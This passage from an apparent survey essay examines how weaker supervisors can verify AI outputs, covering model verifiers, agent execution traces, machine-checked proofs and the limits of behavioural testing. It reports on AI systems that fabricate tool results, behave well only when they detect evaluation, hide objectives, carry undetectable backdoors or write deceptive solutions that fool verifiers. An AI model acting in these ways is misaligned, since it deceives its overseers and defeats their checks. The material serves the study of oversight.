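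The table gives the guarantees for the same total effort, allowing for reviewer mistakes and, in the five tests, inadequate replies from the model.

| Method | False products accepted, at most | True products accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

The five tests meet a target of at most 5 per cent false acceptance and 10 per cent false rejection, but the full multiplication does not. Four tests would accept too many wrong answers, and six would reject too many correct ones.

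Each small check gets only a fraction of the total effort, and a true claim must pass every one, so splitting helps only if the small checks are easy enough to offset both disadvantages. In this example, the reviewer must perform each small check correctly about 98.9 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the full multiplication.

The figures for mental load are assumptions, and halving the figure for the full multiplication would bring that method within both targets. The comparison is also unfair to it, because it counts every mistake as accepting a false product, whereas an arithmetic slip would usually produce a mismatch and lead to a rejection. The example shows that splitting can help, but not that it would help a real reviewer.

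Experiments with people give some reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Simulations with a model as the reviewer

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations without human participants, in which a second language model acted as the reviewer. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster introduced this set-up in *Trust but Verify* (2026). One model answers a question and supports its answer with three to five specific claims. The reviewer accepts, rejects or challenges the weakest claim, and the first model can then defend or change its answer. An answer counts as accepted only if the reviewer approves it and the first model never changed it.

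The multiple-choice questions came from two sets. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The other 513 questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a harder test that covers many academic subjects.

| Questions | Answering model and verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% | 94% |
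| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% | 98% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57% | 3 of 8 | 97% |
| HLE | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% | 15% |
| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% | 59% |

When Haiku accepted an answer on GPQA, the odds that it was right rose by a factor of about 4.5. On HLE, the odds fell slightly, to about 0.8 times what they were before the check, though this could be chance. Haiku may not have known enough to check HLE's harder questions. Gemini's 97 per cent on GPQA compares with 91 per cent for its other answers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

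These results may also vary from run to run. For Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA, Sedoc and colleagues report that 77 per cent of answers counted as accepted, and 84 per cent of those were right. In the table above, only 55 per cent counted as accepted.

In a further test, Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the right answers to the GPQA questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. When the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could be due to chance.

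Haiku had accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes, 7 out of 47. This could also be chance, but honest mistakes tend to occur on hard questions, where a weaker verifier is least able to notice them. The deliberate errors covered every question, including the easy ones, so a test based on them could make a verifier seem more reliable than it is.

None of this tests the guarantees for human reviewers. The verifier models chose their own challenges and did not use an acceptance threshold or checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim.

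### More attempts or more verdicts

A supervisor with a model judge can use extra computing power to get more verdicts from the judge or more attempts at the question. Suppose a model solves a problem 30 per cent of the time. If its attempts are independent, at least one of ten will be right 97 per cent of the time, but a supervisor who picks one at random will still pick a right one only 30 per cent of the time. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the generation-verification gap as the share of questions with at least one right attempt, minus the share for which the supervisor selects a right one.

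One way to choose is to take the most common answer, which needs no judge. Another is to have a judge write out several assessments of each attempt and choose the attempt with the highest average score. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two methods at equal computing cost. With $S$ attempts and $V$ verdicts on each, the cost is proportional to

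$$S\,(1+\lambda V),$$

where $\lambda$ is the length of a verdict relative to an attempt. Their trained judge had a $\lambda$ of 2, so one attempt with 32 verdicts cost as much as 65 attempts.

For the same number of attempts, the judge did better than the majority vote. But when Singhi and colleagues included the computing used to produce the verdicts, the judge needed eight times as much computing to match the vote. The majority vote stopped improving at about 128 attempts, and beating its best result by 3.8 per cent took 128 times as much computing. These figures come from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on school competition mathematics. The researchers found the same general pattern with larger models and with one trained to reason at length.

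The judge helped most on hard problems, where the most common answer is often wrong. *Heimdall* (2025), another study of repeated verdicts, found four problems for which only one of 256 attempts was right, and a majority vote is very unlikely to select that attempt. Voting is also hard to apply to proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem can look completely different. A supervisor who needs a proof may therefore have to rely on verdicts, even when voting would take less compute for a numerical answer.

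A few verification attempts can raise accuracy a lot on some tests and not at all on others. In *Solve-Detect-Verify* (2025), a procedure with eight short verification attempts raised accuracy from 56.6 to 73.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 43.3 to 50.0 per cent on the 2025 AIME. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so these gains amount to five problems in 2024 and two in 2025. The procedure did not improve accuracy on CNMO, a Chinese competition.

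A judge can also use less compute by not writing out its verdicts. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) compares written assessments with a judge that reads each attempt once and outputs a score. Scoring this way leaves more of a small compute budget for further attempts.

All these methods choose the best of several attempts, but a supervisor often has to decide whether to accept any of them. If every attempt is wrong, the highest score goes to a wrong answer. More attempts also give the model more chances to produce an error that the judge can't detect. If 1 per cent of attempts contain such an error, 100 independent attempts will include at least one 63 per cent of the time.

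### Why asking the same judge again stops helping

Repeated verdicts cancel out a judge's random mistakes. *Heimdall* found that scores become more stable as the number of verdicts grows. But a stable score can still be wrong if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

Suppose that 80 per cent of a model's wrong answers contain ordinary errors, and the judge accepts these answers 20 per cent of the time. The other 20 per cent contain a kind of error the judge doesn't understand, and it accepts these 90 per cent of the time. With a single verdict, the judge accepts 34 per cent of wrong answers. Taking the majority of five independent verdicts lowers this to 24 per cent, and the majority of 15 lowers it to 20 per cent. Further verdicts bring almost no improvement, because the judge already catches nearly all the ordinary errors and will keep accepting answers with errors it doesn't understand.

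A second judge with different blind spots could catch some of those remaining errors. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested combinations of 33 model judges and scoring models, whose success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. Because some were much better than others, weighting them by accuracy did up to 11.2 points better than a plain average. The researchers set those weights using the correct answers to the test questions, which a supervisor wouldn't have. When they labelled only 1 per cent of the data to set the weights, accuracy fell by about 20 per cent.

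Their alternative, Weaver, estimates most of what it needs from how often the judges agree. Suppose half the answers are right, and three judges are each equally accurate on right and wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent and judges $i$ and $j$ have accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$, their agreement rate $A_{ij}$ satisfies

$$2A_{ij}-1 = (2p_i-1)(2p_j-1).$$

With three judges there are three such equations and three unknown accuracies. If the agreement rates are 74, 66 and 62 per cent, and the judges do better than chance, their accuracies must be 90, 80 and 70 per cent. A supervisor can't learn a judge's accuracy from that judge's verdicts alone, as an earlier section explained.

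The calculation fails if judges share mistakes. If the second and third judges make enough of the same mistakes to agree 74 per cent of the time instead of 62, the equations give accuracies of 78, 92 and 78 per cent. The second judge then appears most accurate, although the first still is. Weaver's basic model assumes that judges make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for language models trained on similar data.

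In the researchers' tests, Weaver still raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B to 87.7 per cent, about the level of OpenAI's o3-mini, using judges no larger than Llama itself. The researchers also trained a much smaller model to imitate the combined scores. It kept about 98 per cent of the benefit and cut verification computing by up to 99.97 per cent. However, the smaller model is likely to inherit any mistakes the judges share.

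### Checking steps or final answers

If a supervisor only needs a number, checking the final answer may be enough. But faulty reasoning can produce a correct answer, so a supervisor who needs a proof has to check the steps. Checking the steps also shows where an error is, which makes it easier to correct.

Checking each step creates the same trade-off as a long human review. If a judge wrongly flags one sound step in 100, independently each time, it will flag at least one step in 18 per cent of correct 20-step solutions and in 99 per cent of correct 500-step proofs. A supervisor who rejected everything with a flagged step would reject almost all the correct long proofs. Having an expert recheck the flagged steps would save many of them, but takes more effort. Singhi and colleagues add that methods that score individual steps need high-quality step-level training data.

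When a judge guides a model's search for an answer, it doesn't always have to check every step. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) varied how often a judge scored unfinished solutions so that the search could drop the weak ones. Frequent scoring was often the safer choice when the computing budget was small. With a larger budget, less frequent scoring became more competitive, especially for strong models that could write longer correct passages unaided. The search could then use the saved computing to explore more solutions. This helps with finding an answer, but it doesn't justify skipping steps when verifying a finished proof.

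### Training models to write checkable answers

A developer can train the model to write answers that take less effort to check, instead of adding more checking. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to check in a limited time.

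Their alternative was to train a small verifier and a larger prover in turn. The verifier learned to predict whether solutions were correct. The prover was told to write either correct solutions that the verifier would accept or wrong ones that would fool it. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also judged the solutions written to be correct more accurately, although only a model had checked solutions during training.

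The same training also produced a version of the model whose deceptive solutions were harder for people to detect, and a developer would have to keep that version from being used. The method also needs problems with known answers, because the rewards depend on whether each solution is correct. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for apparent human approval instead, people accepted more of its wrong answers.

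Kirchner and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained for checkable solutions reached 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 80 per cent for one trained only for correctness. At those rates, a supervisor would get 200 fewer right answers per 1,000 questions, and the clearer solutions would have to prevent enough mistakes to make up for that loss.

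Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns to get the right answer, then a translator rewrites its solution in a form that a small verifier can check. The translator must keep the solver's answer. Training rewards it for convincing the verifier when that answer is right and penalizes it for doing so when the answer is wrong.

| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics |
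|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained for both | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. But the models were small and old, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. Their version of the original method also lost much more accuracy than Kirchner and colleagues' version did, which makes the improvement look larger. Kim and Lee suggest part of that loss may have come from not letting the single model reason before writing its solution.

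There is also a theoretical reason not to treat this training as a guarantee. The verifier in these experiments receives one message and can't ask questions. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) points out that this limits the verifier to problems in NP, as in a debate with no reply. It also shows that, for at least one problem, the best strategies in the single-message game need not form a valid proof system, even though one exists. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the best strategies and valid proof systems are equivalent, but their proof assumes a prover that can learn any strategy, which no real network can.

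A clear solution also may not reflect how the model found its answer. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader verify a solution, from explainability, which concerns the model's reasoning. Kim and Lee's translator, for example, writes its argument after another model has chosen the answer. A reader who checks every step can rely on that argument, but shouldn't take it as a record of what the solver did.

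## What a record of an output's origin can prove

A supervisor who can't judge an answer can often still check where it came from. For example, someone who can't assess a medical claim can confirm that the cited study exists. The table lists four kinds of provenance and what each leaves unproven about whether the answer is true.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
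| Sources | The cited document contains the quoted words | Whether the words support the claim |
| Execution record | The model took a particular step | Whether the step was right |
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Model identity | A particular model produced the text | Whether the text is true |

### Quotations and sources

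A program can confirm a quotation by searching the cited document for the exact words. It can also store a digest of the document, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits it. *CORTEX* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that links each claim to a digest and an exact passage, and rechecks the claim when the digest changes.

They illustrate the need for this with a fictional rule about who may use a service. The minimum age is 50 in the first version, 45 in the second and 49 in the third. A model that quotes the second version accurately would conclude that a 48-year-old qualifies, which is wrong once the third version applies.

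Keerthana and Gupta prove that their system can safely reuse an old conclusion if the sources and relevant facts haven't changed. They note that this doesn't prove that anyone interpreted the sources correctly. In the debate experiments described earlier, judges who saw genuine quotations still reached some wrong verdicts. Accurate quotations can also be incomplete. If a model claims that all 12 of a company's suppliers passed inspection and quotes genuine favourable reports on 11 of them, the twelfth may still have failed.

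### What an agent did

An AI agent calls tools, for example to look up an account or save a file. Its execution trace records those calls and their results. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the trace helps an automatic verifier.

In one example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report, and the agent replies only that it has done so. The trace shows that the agent took the required step of looking up the right account before it reported the total. But the saved report gives spending at Amazon as $1,147, while the account data showed $1,832.48.

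The main test used 100 tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 had carried out in a simulated environment of personal data. Human graders had decided whether the model met each of 2,586 criteria. Of these, 2,175 were about the outcome, such as a value in the saved report, and 411 were about the process, such as the order of two steps.

The researchers scored each verifier on how well it identified the criteria that the agent had failed. Precision $P$ is the share of reported failures that are real, and recall $R$ is the share of real failures that the verifier reports. The F1 score combines them:

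$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Sanayei and colleagues' verifier, Sauron, had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.97, for an F1 of 0.96. All the verifiers in the table ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the cost covers all 100 tasks.

| Verifier | Sees final state | Sees trace | F1, outcome | F1, process | F1, all | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Yes | Yes | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | Yes | No | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 | $388 |
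| Archipelago | Yes | No | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | $2,058 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Yes | Yes | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.52 | $235 |
| Autorubric | No | No | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.65 | $76 |

Sauron's lead over Gandalf was larger on process criteria, as expected if the trace helps. Gandalf still scored 0.90 on them without the trace, because some steps leave evidence in the final state and a verifier can sometimes guess others from the agent's reply. Agent-as-a-Judge had both the state and the trace but reported failures on 1,093 criteria that the agent had met.

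Guessing what an agent did from its reply is risky if the agent claims work it didn't do. The researchers therefore made 637 pairs of records, inserting a fault into one record of each pair. Some faults were false claims in the reply, and others were missing tool calls or altered values in the final state.

| Verifier | Faults detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf, without trace | 52% | 43% |
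| Gandalf, with trace | 74% | 7% |
| Autorubric, without trace | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric, with trace | 84% | 13% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% |

The trace helped both Gandalf and Autorubric, but neither performed nearly as well as Sauron. Gandalf did particularly badly when it had to compare the trace with the final state. In one group of faults, a tool had reported saving a value that was missing from the final state. Even with the trace, Gandalf's detection rate on these faults was ten points lower than its false alarm rate, whereas Sauron made no errors.

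The scoring harshly penalizes a verifier that declines to answer, counting an error on both records in a pair. When the only fault was an altered value in the final state, Autorubric's detection rate was 94 points below its false alarm rate. Autorubric has no access to the final state, so the two records were identical in the data it received, and giving both the same verdict would have produced a difference of zero. So it almost certainly declined to answer in most cases, which a supervisor might prefer to a guess.

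In Sauron, one model searches the trace and the final state and proposes specific claims, citing the location of the evidence for each. A program or a separate model call then checks each claim against the cited material. In a smaller test, removing access to the trace lowered Sauron's F1 by 0.15, while removing the claim checks lowered it by only 0.03 and reduced the cost by 40 per cent. Gandalf's results suggest that a verifier with access to the trace also has to compare it with the final state.

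Even with good evidence, a verdict can depend on how the grader reads the criterion. Sauron and the human graders disagreed on 65 criteria, and 62 of those disagreements were about the criterion's meaning, not the evidence. For example, one criterion required the report to give a billing date of May 22, 2026. The report said only "May 22", which the human graders accepted but Sauron did not.

Sauron was less successful at locating errors that agents had made unprompted. On traces from general assistant tasks, it found 73 per cent of the places that human annotators had marked as errors, and it identified both the place and the type of error 44 per cent of the time. On software tasks, those figures were 43 and 10 per cent. Sanayei and colleagues warn that text an agent writes into its files could mislead the model-based checks, and they didn't test Sauron on an agent trained to fool it.

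### Letting a solver combine the facts

A judge may read every fact in a trace correctly and still combine them wrongly. Suppose a user wants a trip for at most $800, with a hotel stay that doesn't begin before the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. The total is within budget, but a judge that concentrates on the price may miss that the hotel stay begins a day before the flight arrives.

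In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) use a language model only to extract simple facts like these. Z3, a program for logical reasoning, then checks whether the facts satisfy the rules. The researchers tested the method on agents that sometimes invented results when a tool failed. The table shows the percentage of cases that Claude Opus 4.5 correctly classified as honest or deceptive. The agents were versions of Qwen 2.5, with sizes given in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

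| Agent's size | Claude judging directly | Claude with FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 71.3% | 96.8% |
| 14 billion | 68.9% | 92.9% |
| 32 billion | 66.6% | 96.9% |
| 72 billion | 63.2% | 94.2% |

The researchers also paired Qwen judges of all four sizes with Qwen agents of all four sizes. FormalJudge's accuracy was between 91 and 96 per cent for every agent size. With this method, a judge with 7 billion parameters exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on agents with 72 billion. The accuracy of other methods fell from 78–85 per cent on the smallest agents to 62–71 per cent on the largest.

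This is encouraging for a weak supervisor, but the test suited the method unusually well. One of FormalJudge's rules classifies an agent as deceptive if a tool failed and the agent gave a substantive answer without disclosing the failure. The researchers used almost the same rule to decide which cases were deceptive. The results therefore show that a small model can extract the relevant facts when someone has already supplied the right rule.

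The solver may also have contributed less to FormalJudge's results than the prepared list of 15 facts and the rules for combining them. In the paper's worked example, the extracted facts have fixed values, so an ordinary line of code could apply the rule just as reliably. The paper compared FormalJudge with a judge that wrote Python checks, but that judge had to devise its own rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the solver's contribution.

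On two broader tests, one of safe behaviour and one of following users' requirements, FormalJudge was 64 to 84 per cent accurate, depending on the agent. It was still more accurate than Claude judging directly. But many of the reference labels came from large models, including Claude, so these figures partly measure agreement among models.

The solver's conclusion is only as reliable as the facts it receives. If a model has an independent 99 per cent chance of extracting each fact correctly, it has a 97 per cent chance of getting three facts right and an 86 per cent chance of getting all 15 right. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most of the remaining errors came from extracting facts or from turning the user's instructions into rules. They also claim that the method is immune to persuasion, because the solver never receives the agent's arguments. But a language model must read the agent's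 final message to decide whether it disclosed a problem, and a misleading message could affect that decision.

### Machine-checked mathematics

A mathematical proof in Lean avoids the extraction problem because the code contains every step. A small program at the core of Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones and from accepted axioms. Unless that program has a fault, it rejects any invalid proof, however clever the author. The supervisor can skip the proof but still has to read the statement it proves and any new definitions the statement uses.

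Reading the statement can be difficult because formal language has its own conventions. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean would therefore accept a proof that $a - b = 0$ whenever $a$ is smaller than $b$, although this is false in ordinary arithmetic. A theorem with an impossible assumption is also easy to prove, but it establishes nothing of interest.

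In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results, and Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean code had no steps left unproved. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs. Lean can't test originality, however, and mathematicians later found one result less original than it had first appeared, according to Scientific American, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

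The 722 manuscripts from October came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. If each family has one main result, about 156 main results (42 per cent) have Lean proofs and about 216 do not.

OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors. It promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public. A representative said the company had published about half the results without fully verifying them, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

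The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew and the 14 it revised make up 2.4 per cent of the release. This share doesn't measure the error rate, because nobody could have checked all 722 manuscripts in a day and some of the revisions were minor. Accounts differ on who found the error behind the withdrawals. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit.

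Outside checking has otherwise settled little. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but hasn't endorsed the findings. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. If that paper has a Lean proof, the colleague could accept the theorem without understanding the argument, but without one he has little basis for accepting it.

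The manuscripts without Lean proofs need caution, as an earlier case shows. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems in February 2026 and at first expressed confidence in one attempt that experts later judged incorrect.

When a result has a Lean proof, someone still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. The Lean code may also differ from the paper's argument, as the Navier–Stokes case showed. Even the intended statement may be unclear. According to Infobae, several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions and suggested that the model had posed them itself. If they are right, there may be no independent human version of those questions to compare with the Lean code.

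### Which model produced the text

OpenAI didn't name the model that produced the manuscripts. This hardly matters for a theorem with a Lean proof, because the proof is equally valid whoever wrote it. It matters more for unchecked work, because one model's reliability record doesn't apply to another. For example, if a provider secretly replaced a model that is right 90 per cent of the time with one that is right half the time, the share of right answers among those accepted by the judge from the first section would fall from 96 to 75 per cent.

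An auditor can detect such a replacement by repeating the generation. This requires a copy of the claimed model, the prompt, the settings and the random numbers used. For each token in the output, the auditor gives the model the preceding text, lets it choose the next token and compares that choice with the actual token. If the provider's claim is true, the tokens should match, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding on different computers.

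Suppose the tokens differ 1 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 10 per cent of the time when the provider used another model or other settings. The auditor checks 200 tokens and rejects the claim if more than eight differ. If the differences are independent, the auditor rejects about one in 5,000 true claims and accepts about one in 700 false ones.

A slightly altered copy of the model is harder to detect. If it produces differences on 1.5 per cent of tokens instead of 1 per cent, the auditor needs about 8,000 tokens to keep both error rates near 2 per cent. The 1 and 1.5 per cent figures are illustrative, and an auditor would have to measure the real ones for each model and type of computer.

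Most supervisors don't have a copy of a commercial model, but *Towards Computational Provenance* (Belay, 2026) describes methods that might help them. SVIP uses processed data from inside a model to test a remote provider's claim about that model. SafetyNets provides a mathematical proof that a provider ran a neural network correctly. These checks can succeed even when the model's answer is false, because the right model can make mistakes.

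### Evidence of an internal state

Two runs of the same model can also reach the same answer through different internal computations. A model's written explanation may not reveal the difference, since it is itself generated text. In August 2026, Belay proposed making the wording of an output carry evidence of a particular internal state that affected the computation.

Belay trained small neural networks on a task with four input numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each from 0 to 15. The networks had to calculate

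$$z_2 = (a+b+c) \bmod 16, \qquad z_3 = (5z_2+d) \bmod 16, \qquad y = z_3 \bmod 8,$$

where "mod" means the remainder after division. Their design forced every answer $y$ to depend on the two intermediate values, $z_2$ and $z_3$.

For the inputs 1, 1, 2 and 1, the correct intermediate values are 4 and 5, and the answer is 5. Belay reran the network and replaced the 4 with a 12. The second intermediate value changed to 13, but the answer was still 5, because 5 and 13 leave the same remainder when divided by 8. Someone who saw only the answer couldn't tell the two runs apart.

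Separate software recorded the value of $z_2$ that the network used and protected the record with a secret key, so that a verifier could detect any change. The recorded value influenced the wording of a short report, which had 24 places where any of eight words would fit, such as "Here", "Now" or "Presently". Each possible value of $z_2$ made four of the eight words slightly more likely. A detector compared the words in eight such reports with the patterns for all 16 values and identified the value the network had used.

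The method worked on all 128 pairs of runs in each of two test sets, for both types of network. By the $3/m$ rule, 128 successes without a failure support a failure rate below about 2.3 per cent. But the networks had 12,648 and 546,088 parameters, far fewer than the language models discussed above. Belay had also built the intermediate values into the networks and trained the networks to produce them.

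The evidence could be useful even when the answer is right. In the example, it would show that the second run used 12 instead of 4, but only someone who knew the correct value would recognize the error. The supervisor would also have to trust the software that recorded the state and chose the wording, because anyone who controlled that software and the key could produce any pattern. Rewriting the report could also remove the signal, since it consists only of word choices.

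Belay also trained three transformers only to give the right answer, without specifying which intermediate values to use. All three learned the task perfectly. In the one Belay examined, simple tests of the internal activations found no intermediate state that met the requirements, so there was nothing suitable to record.

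## What access to the model's internals adds

Belay could search those transformers for an intermediate state only because their activations were available. Users of a commercial model normally get its answers and whatever the developer publishes about it, though auditors sometimes get more.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Question the auditor can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Answers to prompts the auditor chooses | How often does the model fail on tasks like these? |
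| Documentation | The developer's records of training, tests and incidents | What did the developer test, and what did it report? |
| Activations and gradients | The values the model computes for an input, and how much its output would change if they changed | Does the model represent something that its answer leaves out? |
| Full weights and training data | Everything needed to run, alter and retrain the model | What did the model learn from, and how does it behave once altered? |

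These levels describe what developers can hand over in practice, unlike the four formal levels that Dwork and colleagues defined. An auditor who can save and restore the whole model can also rewind it without understanding its weights.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept a model's outputs as sufficient evidence that it has some capability or that its bias stays within a stated bound. One successful demonstration proves a capability. But a model's passing every test can't prove that it lacks a hidden objective, because a model that hid its objective during testing would pass too. None of the seven laws and guidelines Seth and Sankarapu examined, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53, consistently matched its safety claims to the access that independent auditors have.

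### Two models with the same test record

In February 2026, Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, stated this problem formally. A hypothesis $\theta$ describes how a model would behave in every possible interaction, and a test regime $E$ shows the evaluator only some of them. Let $P_\theta(D)$ be the probability that the tests produce the record $D$ if $\theta$ is true. Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under $E$ if

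$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D) \quad \text{for every possible record } D.$$

No analysis of the test records can then tell the evaluator which hypothesis is true, although the two models may behave very differently elsewhere.

Suppose two models keep a company's accounts. One reports every discrepancy it finds, and the other reports them only when something in the prompt suggests a test. If all 3,000 of the evaluator's prompts contain such a clue, both models will pass every time. These passes don't show that either model's failure rate is below one in 1,000, as the $3/m$ rule would normally imply, because the rule requires a random sample of the model's work and the tests include only prompts on which both models behave well.

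Santos-Grueiro calls a model evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any signal correlated with the test. This includes a model that has merely overfitted to the style of safety tests, even if it doesn't reliably recognise tests or intend to deceive anyone. To demonstrate this, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, to comply when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. Ordinary supervised training was enough to produce this behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show how often models develop it without being trained to.

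Current models seem to meet the condition to some extent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that frontier models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI also found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

A supervisor can avoid part of the problem by checking a random sample of the model's real work after the model has finished it. Because nothing distinguishes the checked tasks in advance, the $3/m$ rule applies again. But random checks usually miss rare failures, and a single failure could do great harm. If the model misbehaves on one task in 100,000, 3,000 checks have a 97 per cent chance of finding no misbehaviour.

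Santos-Grueiro concludes that evaluators need information beyond inputs and outputs. The extra information helps only if it lets the evaluator see a difference between the two models. Suppose two twenty-line programs are identical except that one has an extra instruction that takes effect in 2030. Until then their outputs match, and a log of the values they compute may match too, but an auditor could find the extra instruction by reading the code. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody has a general method for working out from them what the model will do in untested situations.

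### What Rice's theorem does and doesn't forbid

Some questions about a program can remain unanswered even when its code is readable. In 1953, Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

No algorithm can always determine whether a program will ever print the word "harm". For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q with its printing switched off, then prints "harm". The new program prints the word if and only if Q finishes, so an algorithm that could always predict the printing could also determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

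The theorem concerns what programs do, not how they are written, so an algorithm can still check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines. It also doesn't prevent anyone from checking a single output. A supervisor can confirm that a list of names is in alphabetical order without knowing anything about the program that sorted it.

The theorem also doesn't prevent a proof that one particular program is safe. It excludes only a method that gives the right answer for every program, so a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" can still be right whenever it gives a verdict. The theorem may also not apply to restricted classes of programs. For example, a network with a fixed number of layers that reads 100 tokens and outputs one more always finishes, so an auditor could in principle test every input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ inputs, too many to test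 in practice.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify lasting safety for a system that is general and can modify itself. The argument uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide for every system whether a modification preserves safety. But a supervisor could permit only modifications that come with a proof of safety, though it would then refuse some safe ones. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. The theorem doesn't show how large those sacrifices would have to be.

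### Backdoors that efficient tests can't find

A backdoor lets someone who knows a secret change a model's outputs. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no auditor with limited computing power can detect.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves a limit on auditors who can only query a model. If secure digital signatures exist, a trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), and the auditor will have no practical way to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Someone with the secret key can change the model's output by slightly changing an input. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stays essentially the same, so a measured error rate remains correct for those inputs but can't be used to detect the backdoor.

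Another theorem shows that, for a particular training method, auditors who have all the weights and the training data cannot efficiently distinguish a model with a backdoor from an honestly trained one. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are too hard to solve in practice.

The theorem for full access is much narrower than the one for queries. It covers random Fourier features, a method that chooses many of a network's weights at random and trains only the rest. Developers don't train large language models this way. The dishonest trainer also tampers only with the random choices, so an auditor who supplied the random numbers and confirmed their use could rule out this kind of backdoor. If the lattice assumption is true, the theorem refutes the claim that a competent auditor with full access can always find a backdoor. It doesn't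 imply that honest training produces undetectable behaviour.

### Why a trusted system must sometimes abstain

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a different kind of limit, presented at FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing. It concerns systems that can answer a question or say "don't know". Their definitions are stricter than the everyday meanings of the words:

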